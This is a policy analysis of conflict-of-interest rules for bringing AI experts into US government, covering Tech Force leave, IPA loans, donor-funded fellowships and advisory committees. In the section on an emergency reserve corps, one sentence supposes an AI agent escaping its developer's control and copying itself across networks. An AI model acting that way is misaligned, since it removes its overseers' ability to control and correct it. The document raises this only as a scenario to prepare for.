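| Whether people outside government get the same | Stock also vests during medical, parental and other leave | Favourable, and more so if staff have taken leave for other outside jobs |
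| Whether payment depends on government service | Amounts and dates fixed in December 2024 | Favourable |

The last factor is central to the reasoning. Company A set the terms before anyone discussed a government job, and the stock would vest on the same dates whether the employee was working or on parental leave. The office compared this with its 1976 advice on White House Fellows, who spend a year working for senior officials. Under that advice, their companies could count the year towards seniority, and so towards longer holidays later, but could not give them several weeks' paid holiday as a reward for it. The office admitted that vesting stock was "a closer question" than holidays, but concluded that it was permitted.

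This seems to be a correct reading of section 209. But the stock isn't only a reward for past work, since the employee receives it only by staying employed at Company A. The office itself says the stock is partly meant to keep people at the company. An arrangement can therefore comply with section 209 and still give an official a strong reason to stay on good terms with a company that does business with the government.

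The opinion approves the arrangement only in general, so the facts of a particular case could still make it illegal. New stock awarded during government service might break the law, and the office would not say how it would treat a discretionary award made shortly before or after a company nominated someone. It advised companies to make any such awards before choosing nominees. A company might also break the law by giving staff better benefits, such as longer health insurance coverage, on government leave than on leave for other outside work.

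The office did not consider the complicated pay packages of top executives, or stock in start-ups, which often pay in stock to save cash and have less settled policies. OPM had told it that the typical recruit would be "young, relatively inexperienced" and on a standard package. But after the opinion came out, an OPM spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW, a trade publication on government technology, that the opinion would probably be used mainly for the 100-plus managers. Many managers also have standard packages, so this does not invalidate the opinion, but they will fit its assumptions less neatly. Some AI companies will also fit less neatly. Microsoft and Google look much like Company A, but a younger company that sells little except AI models does not, and its employees would need advice specific to their circumstances.

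The reasoning, however, is not specific to technology. The office wrote in a footnote that its conclusions could apply to other employers and recruits in a similar position. Kupor urged readers to look at the footnote and promised more exchange programmes.

### What the opinion leaves to section 208

OPM asked the Office of Legal Counsel to assume that recruits would stay out of "any matter affecting their origin company". The office therefore didn't examine whether recruits could do that and still be useful. Its answer on section 209 also relies on that assumption, because recusal removes most of the worry about a recruit's influence.

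This is a large assumption for frontier AI. An OpenAI manager on leave at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre would still be OpenAI's employee, and would need a waiver to test OpenAI's models or work on industry-wide rules, just as an OpenAI SGE would. Leave is better than splitting the week between the two jobs because the manager stops doing company work, but section 208 forbids the same things in both cases.

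Richard Painter, a White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, saw the same gap. In Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists*, he said of section 208, "That's where the danger is." Painter said that if someone with AI stock had wanted to advise the Bush White House on AI, it would have been "a no-go", because he would not have made an ethics lawyer "babysit" them. Michael Fallings, a lawyer who represents public employees, asked whether an employee on leave would be more loyal to the company or the government.

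Cynthia Brown, senior ethics counsel at the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, objected to the whole exchange. If the government thinks people from industry are better suited to the work, she said, "let them leave their job" and join the government. She also asked why it was replacing a workforce it already had. By Nextgov/FCW's count, the administration had pushed out more than 20,000 technologists the year before. It had also closed in-house teams such as 18F, a technology consultancy inside the General Services Administration.

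Brown's second point is strong for building websites and repairing databases, because the government had people who could do that work and let them go. It is weaker for testing frontier models, which few of those 20,000 can have done. Under her remedy, the employee in the example above would also give up $400,000 of stock for a one-year job paying at most half that, and Kupor may well be right that hardly anyone would accept.

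OPM's spokesperson replied that the opinion gave "much-needed clarity" and would help the government recruit. This does not answer Painter. Kupor had come closer at the launch, when he said OPM had "run down all the various conflict issues" and that recruits would not have to sell their stock. He later told Fortune that OPM would not put someone from a company in a position to make a purchasing decision. That precaution is sensible but narrow, because a manager on leave from a cloud company could still write an agency's technical requirements around the systems they know best, even if someone else signed the contract.

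### Executives in the Army Reserve

The Army took the idea further in June 2025, when it created Detachment 201, a Reserve unit for senior technology executives, and made four of them lieutenant colonels. According to the U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025), they were the chief technology officers of Palantir and Meta, OpenAI's chief product officer, and Bob McGrew, a former research chief at OpenAI who was advising another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. Three more executives joined in June 2026. The executives serve part-time and keep their civilian careers, so they are closer to Sacks than to a Tech Force manager on leave.

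MeriTalk reported that a political action committee had accused the Army of "handing the henhouse keys over to the fox". The committee feared that the tech executives commissioned as officers would use their positions or inside information to help their employers sell AI to the military. On paper, the Army's safeguards are stricter than anything OPM has promised for the Tech Force. In DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026), an Army spokesman said the officers must recuse themselves from any matter that affects their financial interests and file confidential financial disclosures. Lawyers also review each task beforehand, and the officers may not help choose suppliers.

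These limits keep some reservists from working on what they know best. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, said that Shyam Sankar of Palantir "cannot deal with any program AI" as a reservist, but had been very helpful on managing talent. He may have been, but the Army did not need the technology chief of an AI company for that. Others in the unit have worked closer to their own fields, for instance on applying methods from self-driving cars to drones and boats. The Army credits the first four members with influencing its plans for autonomous systems and munitions supply, but it has published few details, so it is hard to judge how much they added.

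### Japan's limits on posts

Japan has had a general law on exchanges between ministries and companies since 1999. Officials can spend time in a company, and company employees can take fixed-term government jobs, usually for up to three years, while remaining employed by their company. The National Personnel Authority, an independent body that oversees the civil service, supervises the system. LawAI has suggested making the Tech Force a two-way exchange as well, so that civil servants could bring knowledge back from the companies.

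Japan's main safeguard bars a ministry from putting a company's employee in a post that handles contracts with that company, or licences and other official decisions about it. The rule is applied once, before the person arrives, and outsiders can check it by comparing the job with the employer. American recusal works matter by matter, so somebody has to notice each conflict as it comes up.

Such a rule is easy to follow in a large ministry with many posts. A small office that tests frontier models would find it harder, because most of its technical staff may have to deal with every major developer. The rule is also aimed at dealings with a single company, so it seems to let industry employees fill posts that draft policy for their whole industry. In AI, such policy can matter more to a company than any one contract.

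### A reserve corps for emergencies

None of these schemes is quick. The Army has cut its process for commissioning civilian specialists from more than 18 months to about six, according to the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026). The Tech Force needed most of a year to get halfway to its goal. Such delays may be tolerable for modernising computer systems, but help that slow would be useless if someone stole a frontier model, or if an AI agent escaped its developer's control and began copying itself across networks. These are two of the emergencies that LawAI wants the government to prepare for, and it thinks officials would need outside specialists within days or weeks.

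Security clearances add to the delay from hiring. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence can take more than a year. The national AI reserve corps that LawAI proposes would therefore vet its members in advance, so that they could start as SGEs as soon as the government called them up. LawAI suggests housing the corps in the White House, the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security or NIST. A cheaper alternative is to keep experts on retainer through contracts that the government can activate at once, though LawAI doubts that this would fill every gap.

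Ethics officers could also deal with conflicts of interest in advance, by reviewing reservists' shares and employers when they joined and planning which reservists to call for an incident at a particular company. But companies might refuse to release their best security staff during a crisis that also threatened them. And if the stolen model were OpenAI's, the people who understood it best would be OpenAI employees. The government would have to give them waivers, or question them as company witnesses and rely on reservists from elsewhere to judge their answers.

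## The case for borrowing experts from universities and nonprofits

US agencies can borrow AI experts from universities, federally funded research centres and nonprofits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA). These employers have no shares to give their staff, so a borrowed expert usually has no unvested stock. The employer may also keep paying the salary, so the expert costs the agency little or nothing.

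Supporters of this approach argue that governments need technical advice from people outside the technology companies. While working on a cybersecurity bill as a congressional aide, Travis Moore found that nobody in Congress could answer his technical questions. He turned to a big technology company, which made him "deeply uncomfortable", as Bordelon (2023) reports in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*. Moore later founded TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices. Technology companies still spend heavily on lobbying. In 2025, Meta spent $26 million, Google $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI $6 million combined, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*.

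The supply of independent experts is limited. LawAI names Redwood Research, METR (a nonprofit that tests frontier models) and some university laboratories that study attacks on AI systems as likely to lend experts. For other skills, such as preventing abuse of AI products already in use, it found that the government would have to rely more heavily on company staff.

### How an IPA assignment works

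An agency starts by finding someone whose employer is eligible. OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act* guidance lists as eligible state, local and tribal governments, universities, federally funded research centres and certain other organisations, which by law must be nonprofits. Companies, even public benefit corporations like Anthropic, cannot lend staff under the Act. Independent researchers do not qualify either, because they have no employer to lend them.

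The lending organization must have employed the person in a career position for at least 90 days. This stops a company engineer from joining a friendly nonprofit one week and entering government through it the next. But 90 days is short enough that an engineer could leave OpenAI in January, join a nonprofit and reach an agency by early summer, perhaps still owning OpenAI shares.

If the lender is a nonprofit new to the programme, the agency must certify that it is eligible, and other agencies can then rely on that certification. The agency, the lender and the expert then agree in writing on the work, the pay and the expert's right to return to the same job or a comparable one. The agency may pay all, some or none of the cost. OPM advises that whoever benefits more should pay more, but the parties can agree otherwise. LawAI notes that a foundation can also give the lender money to cover the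 salary.

An assignment can last two years, and the agency can extend it for up to two more. After four continuous years, the expert must return to the lender for at least 12 months. Either side can end the assignment at any time, even during an emergency, and it ends automatically if the expert leaves the lender.

Borrowed experts can lead projects, assign work and set deadlines, but they cannot fully supervise federal staff. For example, a METR researcher on loan to CAISI could run the test of a new model but could not write the annual appraisals of the permanent staff who worked on it.

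The main conflict-of-interest laws apply whether the agency appoints the expert as a temporary federal employee or takes them on detail, which leaves them employed by the lender. One of these laws, section 209, bans outside pay, but the Act is plainly written for lenders to pay people on detail. Under its pay rule for state and local staff, reproduced in OpenJurist's *5 USC 3374*, the agency owes a detailee only the amount by which their usual salary falls short of the rate for the government job.

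Because section 208 covers an employer's interests, a Georgetown professor on loan must stay out of a decision about a grant to Georgetown. On a plain reading, though, the section does not cover the interests of the employer's donors. If a billionaire funds the professor's research centre and also owns part of an AI company, the professor is still allowed to work on rules that affect that company. Most of the controversy over borrowed experts is about ties like this.

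Arranging a loan typically takes three to six months and can take a year, though repeat loans from the same lender may be faster. OPM says agencies underuse the programme. Universities can also be reluctant to lend staff, and one expert told LawAI that academics sometimes struggle to get leave even in ordinary times. LawAI suggests that Congress consider letting companies lend staff under the Act too, with safeguards against undue influence. This would give agencies many more people to choose from, but it would also bring in the shareholdings and company loyalties that borrowing from nonprofits is meant to avoid.

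### Fellowships that donors pay for

Many outside experts come to Washington through fellowships instead. A nonprofit recruits and usually pays them, and a government office gets their work at little or no cost. The main programmes for AI policy are the Horizon Fellowship, TechCongress and the fellowships of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). In all three, the host office directs the fellow's work.

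| Programme | Who selects the fellows | Who pays | Recent numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Horizon, after which fellows and host offices choose each other | Horizon, mainly with money from foundations and donor funds | More than 80 placed from 2022 to January 2026, with 35 more planned for 2026 |
| TechCongress | TechCongress | Foundations such as Knight and Ford; it was refusing company money in 2023 | 15 in Congress in 2026 |
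| AAAS | AAAS or a partner scientific society | Mostly the federal government, science foundations and nonprofits | 148 in 2025–26, with 102 in the executive branch and 38 in Congress |

The Horizon totals come from the Horizon Institute for Public Service's job notice *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026). They include biotechnology specialists and fellows at think tanks. Applicants go through interviews, reference checks and a paid work test, and successful applicants train part-time for about ten weeks before they approach possible hosts. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists 2027 salaries of $130,000 for most fellows and at least $190,000 for senior ones, plus $17,000 towards benefits. Placements last a year and can be renewed.

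Horizon wants its fellows to stay in public service. Its co-founder and director, Remco Zwetsloot, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that very high salaries would attract people who would never accept government pay afterwards. More than 90% of former fellows have moved into full-time jobs in policy or government. That is high compared with the share of AI PhD graduates who enter government, which is under 1% according to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a funder's case for supporting the group. But the fellows had already chosen to try policy work, and many might have stayed in it without the fellowship.

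In July 2026 Horizon was also recruiting experienced people to work on AI security in executive branch offices as soon as possible. Fellows earn $170,000 to $200,000 or more, and senior fellows earn at least $250,000 (Ogar, 2026, *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*). The senior rate is more than the government can pay most of its own senior scientists. Donors can therefore help agencies fill posts for which the government cannot offer a competitive salary, but this also makes agencies more dependent on the donors.

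TechCongress recruits people with a general interest in technology and is wary of applicants who want to work only on AI. Its fellows still spend much of their time on AI. In TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*, nine of the 15 fellows list AI among their subjects, and they work for members of both parties.

AAAS has run its fellowship programme since 1973. The American Geophysical Union, one of the partner societies, chooses and supports its own congressional fellows, according to AGU's *Review Process*. AAAS's *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026) lists six AI specialists among the 38 fellows in Congress. AAAS had placed more than 270 fellows across the government in 2023, so if the two counts are comparable, the programme has shrunk by almost half.

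Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, told Bordelon that fellows typically leave Congress within a year or two. Moore said two thirds of TechCongress fellows wanted to stay but fewer than a third could, which he blamed on tight budgets.

### Different rules in agencies and in Congress

The executive branch's ethics rules, including section 208, apply to fellows in federal agencies but not to fellows in Congress. A Senate fellow therefore needs no section 208 waiver to help draft a bill on frontier AI, even if an AI company helped pay for the fellowship. The House and Senate each have and enforce their own ethics rules.

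OPM's guidance describes IPA loans only to and from federal agencies, although news reports often say that the Act also lets nonprofits pay for fellows in Congress. Even in agencies, the Act seems an awkward fit for new Horizon fellows. It requires them to have worked for the lender for 90 days before the loan, but Horizon starts paying their full-time salary when the placement begins. OPM also says that agencies should not use IPA loans to help people change careers, which is the Horizon Fellowship's main purpose. An agency may therefore need another legal way to bring in a fellow, or another lender that already employs them.

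In Congress, the main protection is supervision. A spokesperson for Senator Martin Heinrich said that his Horizon fellow always worked under senior aides and that the senator made the decisions. This is a real check because members of Congress have their own views and answer to voters. But an office that takes a fellow because nobody else there understands AI will struggle to tell when the fellow's advice is one-sided.

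### The dispute over Horizon's donors

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows. Three senators leading the work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, wanted the government to license advanced AI, and his fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

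Open Philanthropy also had close ties to AI companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021. One of its staff sat on Anthropic's board, and its former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have specific policy interests.

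Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that these experts would help bring in licences that only a few large companies could obtain. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that rules for frontier models would burden the large companies and spare smaller ones. He called the idea that money motivated the group or its grantees "misguided". Among the companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI had called for licences, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had opposed them because the idea "looks like picking winners". Clark's opposition suggests that licensing would have been a poor way for the donors to enrich Anthropic.

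Another of Raji's objections has more evidence behind it. She thought the network's concern with future catastrophes would distract Congress from existing problems such as biased systems and misinformation. In 2021, Open Philanthropy had designed the original fellowship for people with an interest or expertise in the "long-term societal impacts" of AI, biosecurity and related technologies. Politico also found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, although it welcomed a range of views.

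Levine said Open Philanthropy had no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows, and Zwetsloot said he had run the project independently from the start. But the 2021 terms gave Open Philanthropy a say in whether to renew a fellowship. Zwetsloot told Politico that Horizon did not pursue policy goals, test applicants' beliefs about AI risk or direct fellows to particular offices. He also told the Chronicle that Horizon turned down donors who wanted specific policy outcomes, and that some former employees of AI companies were quite critical of those companies.

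Later placements partly support Zwetsloot. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Some fellows had published essays against the more apocalyptic claims about AI. The article cast suspicion on Horizon because at least two fellows had worked on limiting chip exports to China, a policy many of its donors' allies favour. But many national security officials also favour those limits, so a fellow may support them without donor influence.

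A donor can influence which experts reach Washington even if fellows hold their own opinions and nobody tells them what to say. A programme that attracts people worried about catastrophe will send more of them to Congress. This influence matters more when one donor provides most of the money. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a list of grants to the group, shows $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. The next largest grant it lists for that year was $125,000.

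### Company money at AAAS

In late 2023 AAAS placed six AI fellows in Senate offices, including one at the Banking Committee. Bordelon found that about 35% of the group's funding came directly from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. The rest came from foundations, nonprofits and individuals, including $150,000 from Horizon.

The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was still advising Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI. He suggested it to the head of AAAS over dinner in July and then asked friends at the companies for money. Mundie said he had acted on his own initiative, and that good policy requires talking to "the people who actually are doing the stuff". AAAS said the companies had no say in choosing the fellows or their offices.

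Stretton compared the arrangement to large banks funding staff on the Banking Committee. The comparison is fair because all five companies had an interest in how strictly Congress regulated the industry, even though splitting the cost among rivals gave a fellow little reason to favour one of them. But Bordelon reported no case in which a fellow changed a bill to suit a sponsor. Apart from perhaps a future job, the fellows also had little to gain personally from pleasing the companies.

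The companies could have avoided some of this criticism by giving to AAAS's general programme, where their money would have been a small share of the total and supported scientists in every field. AAAS still runs an AI group in Congress, and Vanderbilt University's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025) lists it among the openings for 2026–27. AAAS's recent announcement names only some of its sponsors, so it is unclear whether AI companies still contribute.

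### Ben Buchanan's loan from Georgetown

A later dispute concerned an IPA loan to the White House. Jason Matheny held senior technology posts under President Biden from March 2021 to June 2022. He had been the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Documents the Washington Examiner obtained for *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) show that Matheny used the IPA to hire Ben Buchanan, a senior CSET researcher, to work on AI policy.

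CSET depended almost entirely on Open Philanthropy, which gave it $97 million from 2019 to 2021. Buchanan helped design the limits on advanced chip exports to China, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep export controls. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz complained to several agencies that experts hired under the IPA might be shaping policy to suit their organisations' funders.

Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and had "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He pointed out that Congress had passed the IPA to bring technical academics into government, and that both Biden and Trump had used it to hire AI experts.

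The documents support Buchanan on who paid for his White House work. Georgetown paid his salary, but the federal government reimbursed it every month. They also show how easily an official can use the IPA to recruit from their former institution, since a loan requires no open competition. But neither fact shows that a donor influenced the chip policy. Anthropic's support for the policy is weak evidence of influence, because it came years after Buchanan was hired and a company can agree with a policy without having caused it.

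Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In the same year, Moskovitz transferred his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. The transfer reduces the conflict because he no longer profits personally if Anthropic does well, but the charity now has more to give away when Anthropic's value rises. Organisations that depend on its grants may therefore still benefit from Anthropic's success, though much less directly than an employee with shares.

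### Academics with industry ties

Academics can also have ties to AI companies. Under OPM's guidance, if a professor has to stop job-related consulting during a loan, the agency may count the lost income as part of their academic pay. For example, the government could replace the fees that a computer scientist had been earning by advising Google. The professor would not need to keep consulting during the loan, but may hope to work for Google again afterwards.

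The leaders of a lending organisation can also have ties to industry. Matheny left the White House to run the RAND Corporation, a large research organisation. In 2023, while leading RAND, he became a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors. RAND said that it had reviewed the position for conflicts and that he had no financial interest in the company. Still, a RAND researcher on loan to CAISSI might have felt awkward about failing an Anthropic model. A government that asked only about the researcher's own shares would have missed the connection.

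### Which safeguards would help

Public funding is the most direct answer to the worry about who pays, and it would not cost much. At Horizon's 2027 rates, an ordinary fellow costs about $150,000 a year, including benefits and training money, so the government could pay for 35 of them for a little over $5 million. In Transformer, Kosar asked why Congress leans on the private sector for expertise "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself?" Zwetsloot also thinks the government should have this expertise permanently and that fellowships are not a long-term solution. But as Buchanan's case shows, public pay doesn't change who funded an expert's earlier work or who may fund it again later.

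If private donors do pay, a pooled fund is safer when no single donor is indispensable and the donors want different things. In 2023 Horizon had an indispensable donor, and the AAAS group's donors arguably wanted the same things. Programmes could also fund one another less. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists Horizon grants of $240,000 to TechCongress and $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists, which has funded technical staff at the White House and in agencies. Organisations that appear independent may therefore rely partly on the same donors.

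Programmes should at least publish who their donors are and how much they give. David Skaggs, a former congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, called for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". In 2023 Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on Horizon fellows since the first grant, and Zwetsloot did not say what share of Horizon's money Open Philanthropy provided. Even with a list of donors, the original source of the money can be unclear. Grantable lists $6.5 million for Horizon in 2022 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money for wealthy clients. Disclosure would let outsiders look for conflicts, but it would not necessarily make the advice less biased.

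Stretton's proposal to keep fellows away from matters that affect their funders is stricter, and it would work well for a funder with narrow interests. But it could bar a Horizon fellow funded by Coefficient Giving from almost all AI policy, because the charity's interests span the whole field. A narrower rule would keep fellows out of matters involving a specific company in which a major donor has a stake. A fellow whose salary came largely from Coefficient Giving could then help write testing rules for all frontier developers, but could not judge whether an Anthropic model had passed.

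## The case for taking outside advice through committees

A government can also leave AI experts in their outside jobs and ask them for advice as a group. Company executives, academics and campaigners argue in a committee, ideally in public, and officials with no ties to any of them decide what to do. Nobody has to sell shares or take a pay cut, and an engineer can give a few days a year without falling behind in the field. Supporters can accept that the advisers are biased, as long as they believe that rivals and critics will correct one another and that officials can recognise self-interested advice.

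The last condition is hard to meet in AI, because the agencies that most need a committee have few experts of their own to judge its advice. Congressional offices that take on fellows have the same problem.

### How the Federal Advisory Committee Act works

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) in 1972, after a House committee found that agencies were using advisory groups extensively without an overall policy. The Senate report on the bill warned that unscrutinised committees could exert "subjective influence not in the public interest", according to *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, a guide for Congress by Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024). In fiscal year 2023, the government had 1,021 committees under the Act, including 264 in the Department of Health and Human Services.

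The Act generally covers any advisory group that the president or an agency sets up or controls, if at least one member is not a permanent federal employee. Before the group can meet, it needs a charter that defines its mission and duties. The charter goes to the agency head, the relevant committees of Congress, the General Services Administration and the Library of Congress, and it lapses after two years unless renewed.

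The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires a committee's members to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the work the committee has to do. An agency that creates a committee on its own authority, rather than under a mandate from Congress or the president, must also write a plan explaining how it will find candidates and which views it wants. The Act sets no quotas, so it is unclear what balance would mean for a committee on frontier AI. Seats for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would balance three competitors, but all three might oppose the same rule.

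A federal officer calls each meeting, approves the agenda and must stay throughout. The agency must announce the meeting in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, at least 15 days ahead. The public can normally attend and can read the committee's records. The committee can only recommend, because the Act leaves the decision to federal officials.

### Advice outside the Act

Agencies can get a good deal of outside advice without following these rules. The Act does not cover groups made up entirely of federal officials, groups that the executive branch does not manage or control, or people an agency brings together to give individual advice. An official can therefore meet with ten AI executives together and ask each for an opinion, as long as the group is not meant to produce a joint recommendation. Congress can also exempt a committee by statute.

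Committees that fall under the Act can still do some of their work in private. Stuessy and Marchsteiner explain that the Act does not apply to subcommittees that report to a parent committee, or to gatherings where members only research an issue or draft papers for a later meeting. A few members could write most of a report this way before the public saw any of it.

Whole meetings can also be closed to the public. ACUS's *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, a guide from a federal agency that studies administrative procedure, notes that the exemptions allowing this come from the Government in the Sunshine Act and protect classified information and trade secrets, among other things. A committee discussing how to defeat the safeguards of an unreleased model would have good reason to meet in private. The public would then have to trust that the members were balanced and honest in the very discussions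 where company staff know most.

### Independent members and representatives

An agency can appoint an outsider to a committee as either a special government employee (SGE) or a representative, and the type of appointment determines which ethics rules apply.

| | SGE | Representative |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Gives their own best judgement on the government's behalf | Puts the view of a company, industry or other group |
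| Government employee? | Yes | No |
| Section 208 and the other conflict statutes | Apply | Do not apply |
| Financial disclosure | Filed with the agency, usually confidentially | Not required |

Suppose the Commerce Department invites an OpenAI engineer to join a committee on testing frontier models. She should serve as a special government employee (SGE) if the department wants her expertise in designing tests, and as a representative if it wants to hear how a testing rule would affect OpenAI. She might say much the same thing in either role, but as a representative she can openly argue for her employer and does not have to disclose her shares.

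The rules are somewhat easier for SGEs on committees than for other SGEs. A regulation lets them work on a particular matter of general applicability, such as a rule for all frontier developers, if it affects their employer only as part of a class. This exemption covers the interest that comes from a job but not shares. The OpenAI engineer could therefore use it only if she had no significant holding and the rule had no distinct effect on OpenAI. Such an effect is a real possibility when the class has half a dozen members.

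If the exemption does not help, the official who appointed her can grant an ethics waiver by certifying that the need for her services outweighs the potential conflict. Congress once capped how many of these waivers the Food and Drug Administration could give its committee members.

Agencies have a reason to prefer the representative label, because it spares them a conflict review and the member a disclosure form. In 2004 GAO found that at least three agencies had long been appointing most or all of their committee members as representatives, even when they wanted the members' own advice on behalf of the government. As a result, members who should have gone through a conflict review never did.

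GAO partly blamed guidance from 1982, which could be read as allowing a field of expertise to be treated as an interest group. It recommended making clear that a class of experts is generally not a "recognizable group of persons" whom a member can represent. GAO's record of the recommendation shows that the Office of Government Ethics issued new guidance in July 2004. By that standard, a member can represent AI developers but not the field of machine learning.

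The guidance had some effect. The Office of Government Ethics (2005) reported a year later that some of the agencies it had reviewed had changed members from representatives to SGEs. But in 2008 GAO told Congress that appointments at the time suggested some agencies might still be misusing the representative label. These findings are old and concern who went through a conflict review, not whether anyone gave bad advice. Researchers have looked for bias more directly by comparing drug committee members' votes with their financial ties.

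Calling a committee member a representative can be more honest than calling them an independent expert. Everyone in the room knows that a representative of Nvidia speaks for Nvidia, and can discount the advice accordingly. The danger comes when an agency presents representatives' advice as the finding of independent experts.

### Eric Schmidt and the National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise it and the president on AI and defence. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the 15-member commission. Its other members included Safra Catz of Oracle, Andy Jassy of Amazon's cloud business and senior scientists from Microsoft and Google. All four companies sold computing to the government or wanted to.

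CNBC reported in 2022 that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the commission. CNBC found no sign that he had broken any ethics rule, and pointed out that Congress had designed the commission to draw on industry. But the public could not see his investments at the time, so readers could not compare them with the commission's advice.

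The commission's final report, published in March 2021, called for the federal government to spend $32 billion a year on non-defence AI research by 2026. Most of the industry would have gained from that, possibly including Schmidt's companies. The report also recommended a digital service academy to train technologists for government and a part-time civilian reserve. Those proposals would have made agencies less dependent on people like Schmidt, so the report did not serve only investors' interests.

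At first the commission met in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, asked for the commission's records and sued in September 2019. That December a federal judge in Washington, Trevor McFadden, ruled that the commission was an agency under the Freedom of Information Act and had to answer requests for documents. The government then argued that an agency could not also be an advisory committee. McFadden disagreed in June 2020 and ruled that FACA required the commission to open its meetings and publish its records.

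The commission began holding public meetings that summer, more than a year after it had started work and about eight months before its final report. The lawsuit showed that courts can enforce FACA, but also that a committee can do much of its work before they do. Even full compliance would not have revealed Schmidt's investments, because the Act gives the public access to a committee's records but not to its members' private finances.

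### The Homeland Security board

In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security announced an AI Safety and Security Board to advise it on protecting power grids, transport and other critical infrastructure. Thirteen of the 22 members ran companies. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and the heads of Delta Air Lines and Occidental Petroleum. The other nine were researchers, civil rights and technology campaigners, and public officials.

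President Biden had told the department to create the board under a section of the Homeland Security Act that lets the secretary exempt a committee from FACA. Congress wrote that section for sensitive security advice, and a discussion of how an attacker could black out a city should not be public. But much of the board's work was less sensitive. Its main product, published in November 2024, was a voluntary framework that set out what cloud providers, AI developers and infrastructure operators should each do to keep AI safe.

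On a board like this, the companies help write their own standards. They may know best which precautions are practical, and the campaigners on the board had a chance to object. But a voluntary framework imposes few demands, so the companies' agreement to it is weak evidence that they would have accepted binding rules. The board had no time to go further before January 2025, when Trump revoked the order behind it and the department ended the memberships of all its advisory committees.

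### The president's science council

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) gives the White House unpaid outside advice. Trump re-established it by order in January 2025, with up to 24 seats (*President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, Federal Register, 2025). The order requires the outside members to have "diverse perspectives and expertise in science, technology, education, and innovation".

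Trump named the first 13 members of the President's Council of Advisors in March 2026. Four have an obvious stake in frontier AI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Google co-founder Sergey Brin are from companies that build the models, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of AMD are from companies that make the chips. Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle sell cloud computing, Michael Dell sells servers, and Marc Andreessen invests in AI start-ups. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) lists the other five members as Jacob DeWitte, Fred Ehrsam, David Friedberg, John Martinis and Bob Mumgaard.

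Martinis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, is the only university scientist on the new council. On the council of Trump's first term, eight of 15 members were university scientists and only two were chief executives, according to Taylor (2026) in *White House Announces PCAST Members*. The other five were heads of research or chief technology officers from industry. By Scientific American's count, the new council has at least nine billionaires.

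The change matters for expertise as well as for conflicts of interest. The case for committees is that they give officials technical knowledge they can't hire, but a council of chief executives is better placed to advise on investment and supply chains. A head of research at an AI company would have a similar stake but probably know much more about how models fail.

The list also doesn't cover the whole industry. Trump left out Altman and Elon Musk, as Goldman (2026) reports in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*, and nobody from Anthropic is on the list. The council therefore lacks three of the main developers, which matters if company interests are supposed to offset one another. It also has no one from a consumer group, a trade union or a nonprofit that tests models. Trump can still fill the empty seats, and the White House said in March that more members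 would follow soon.

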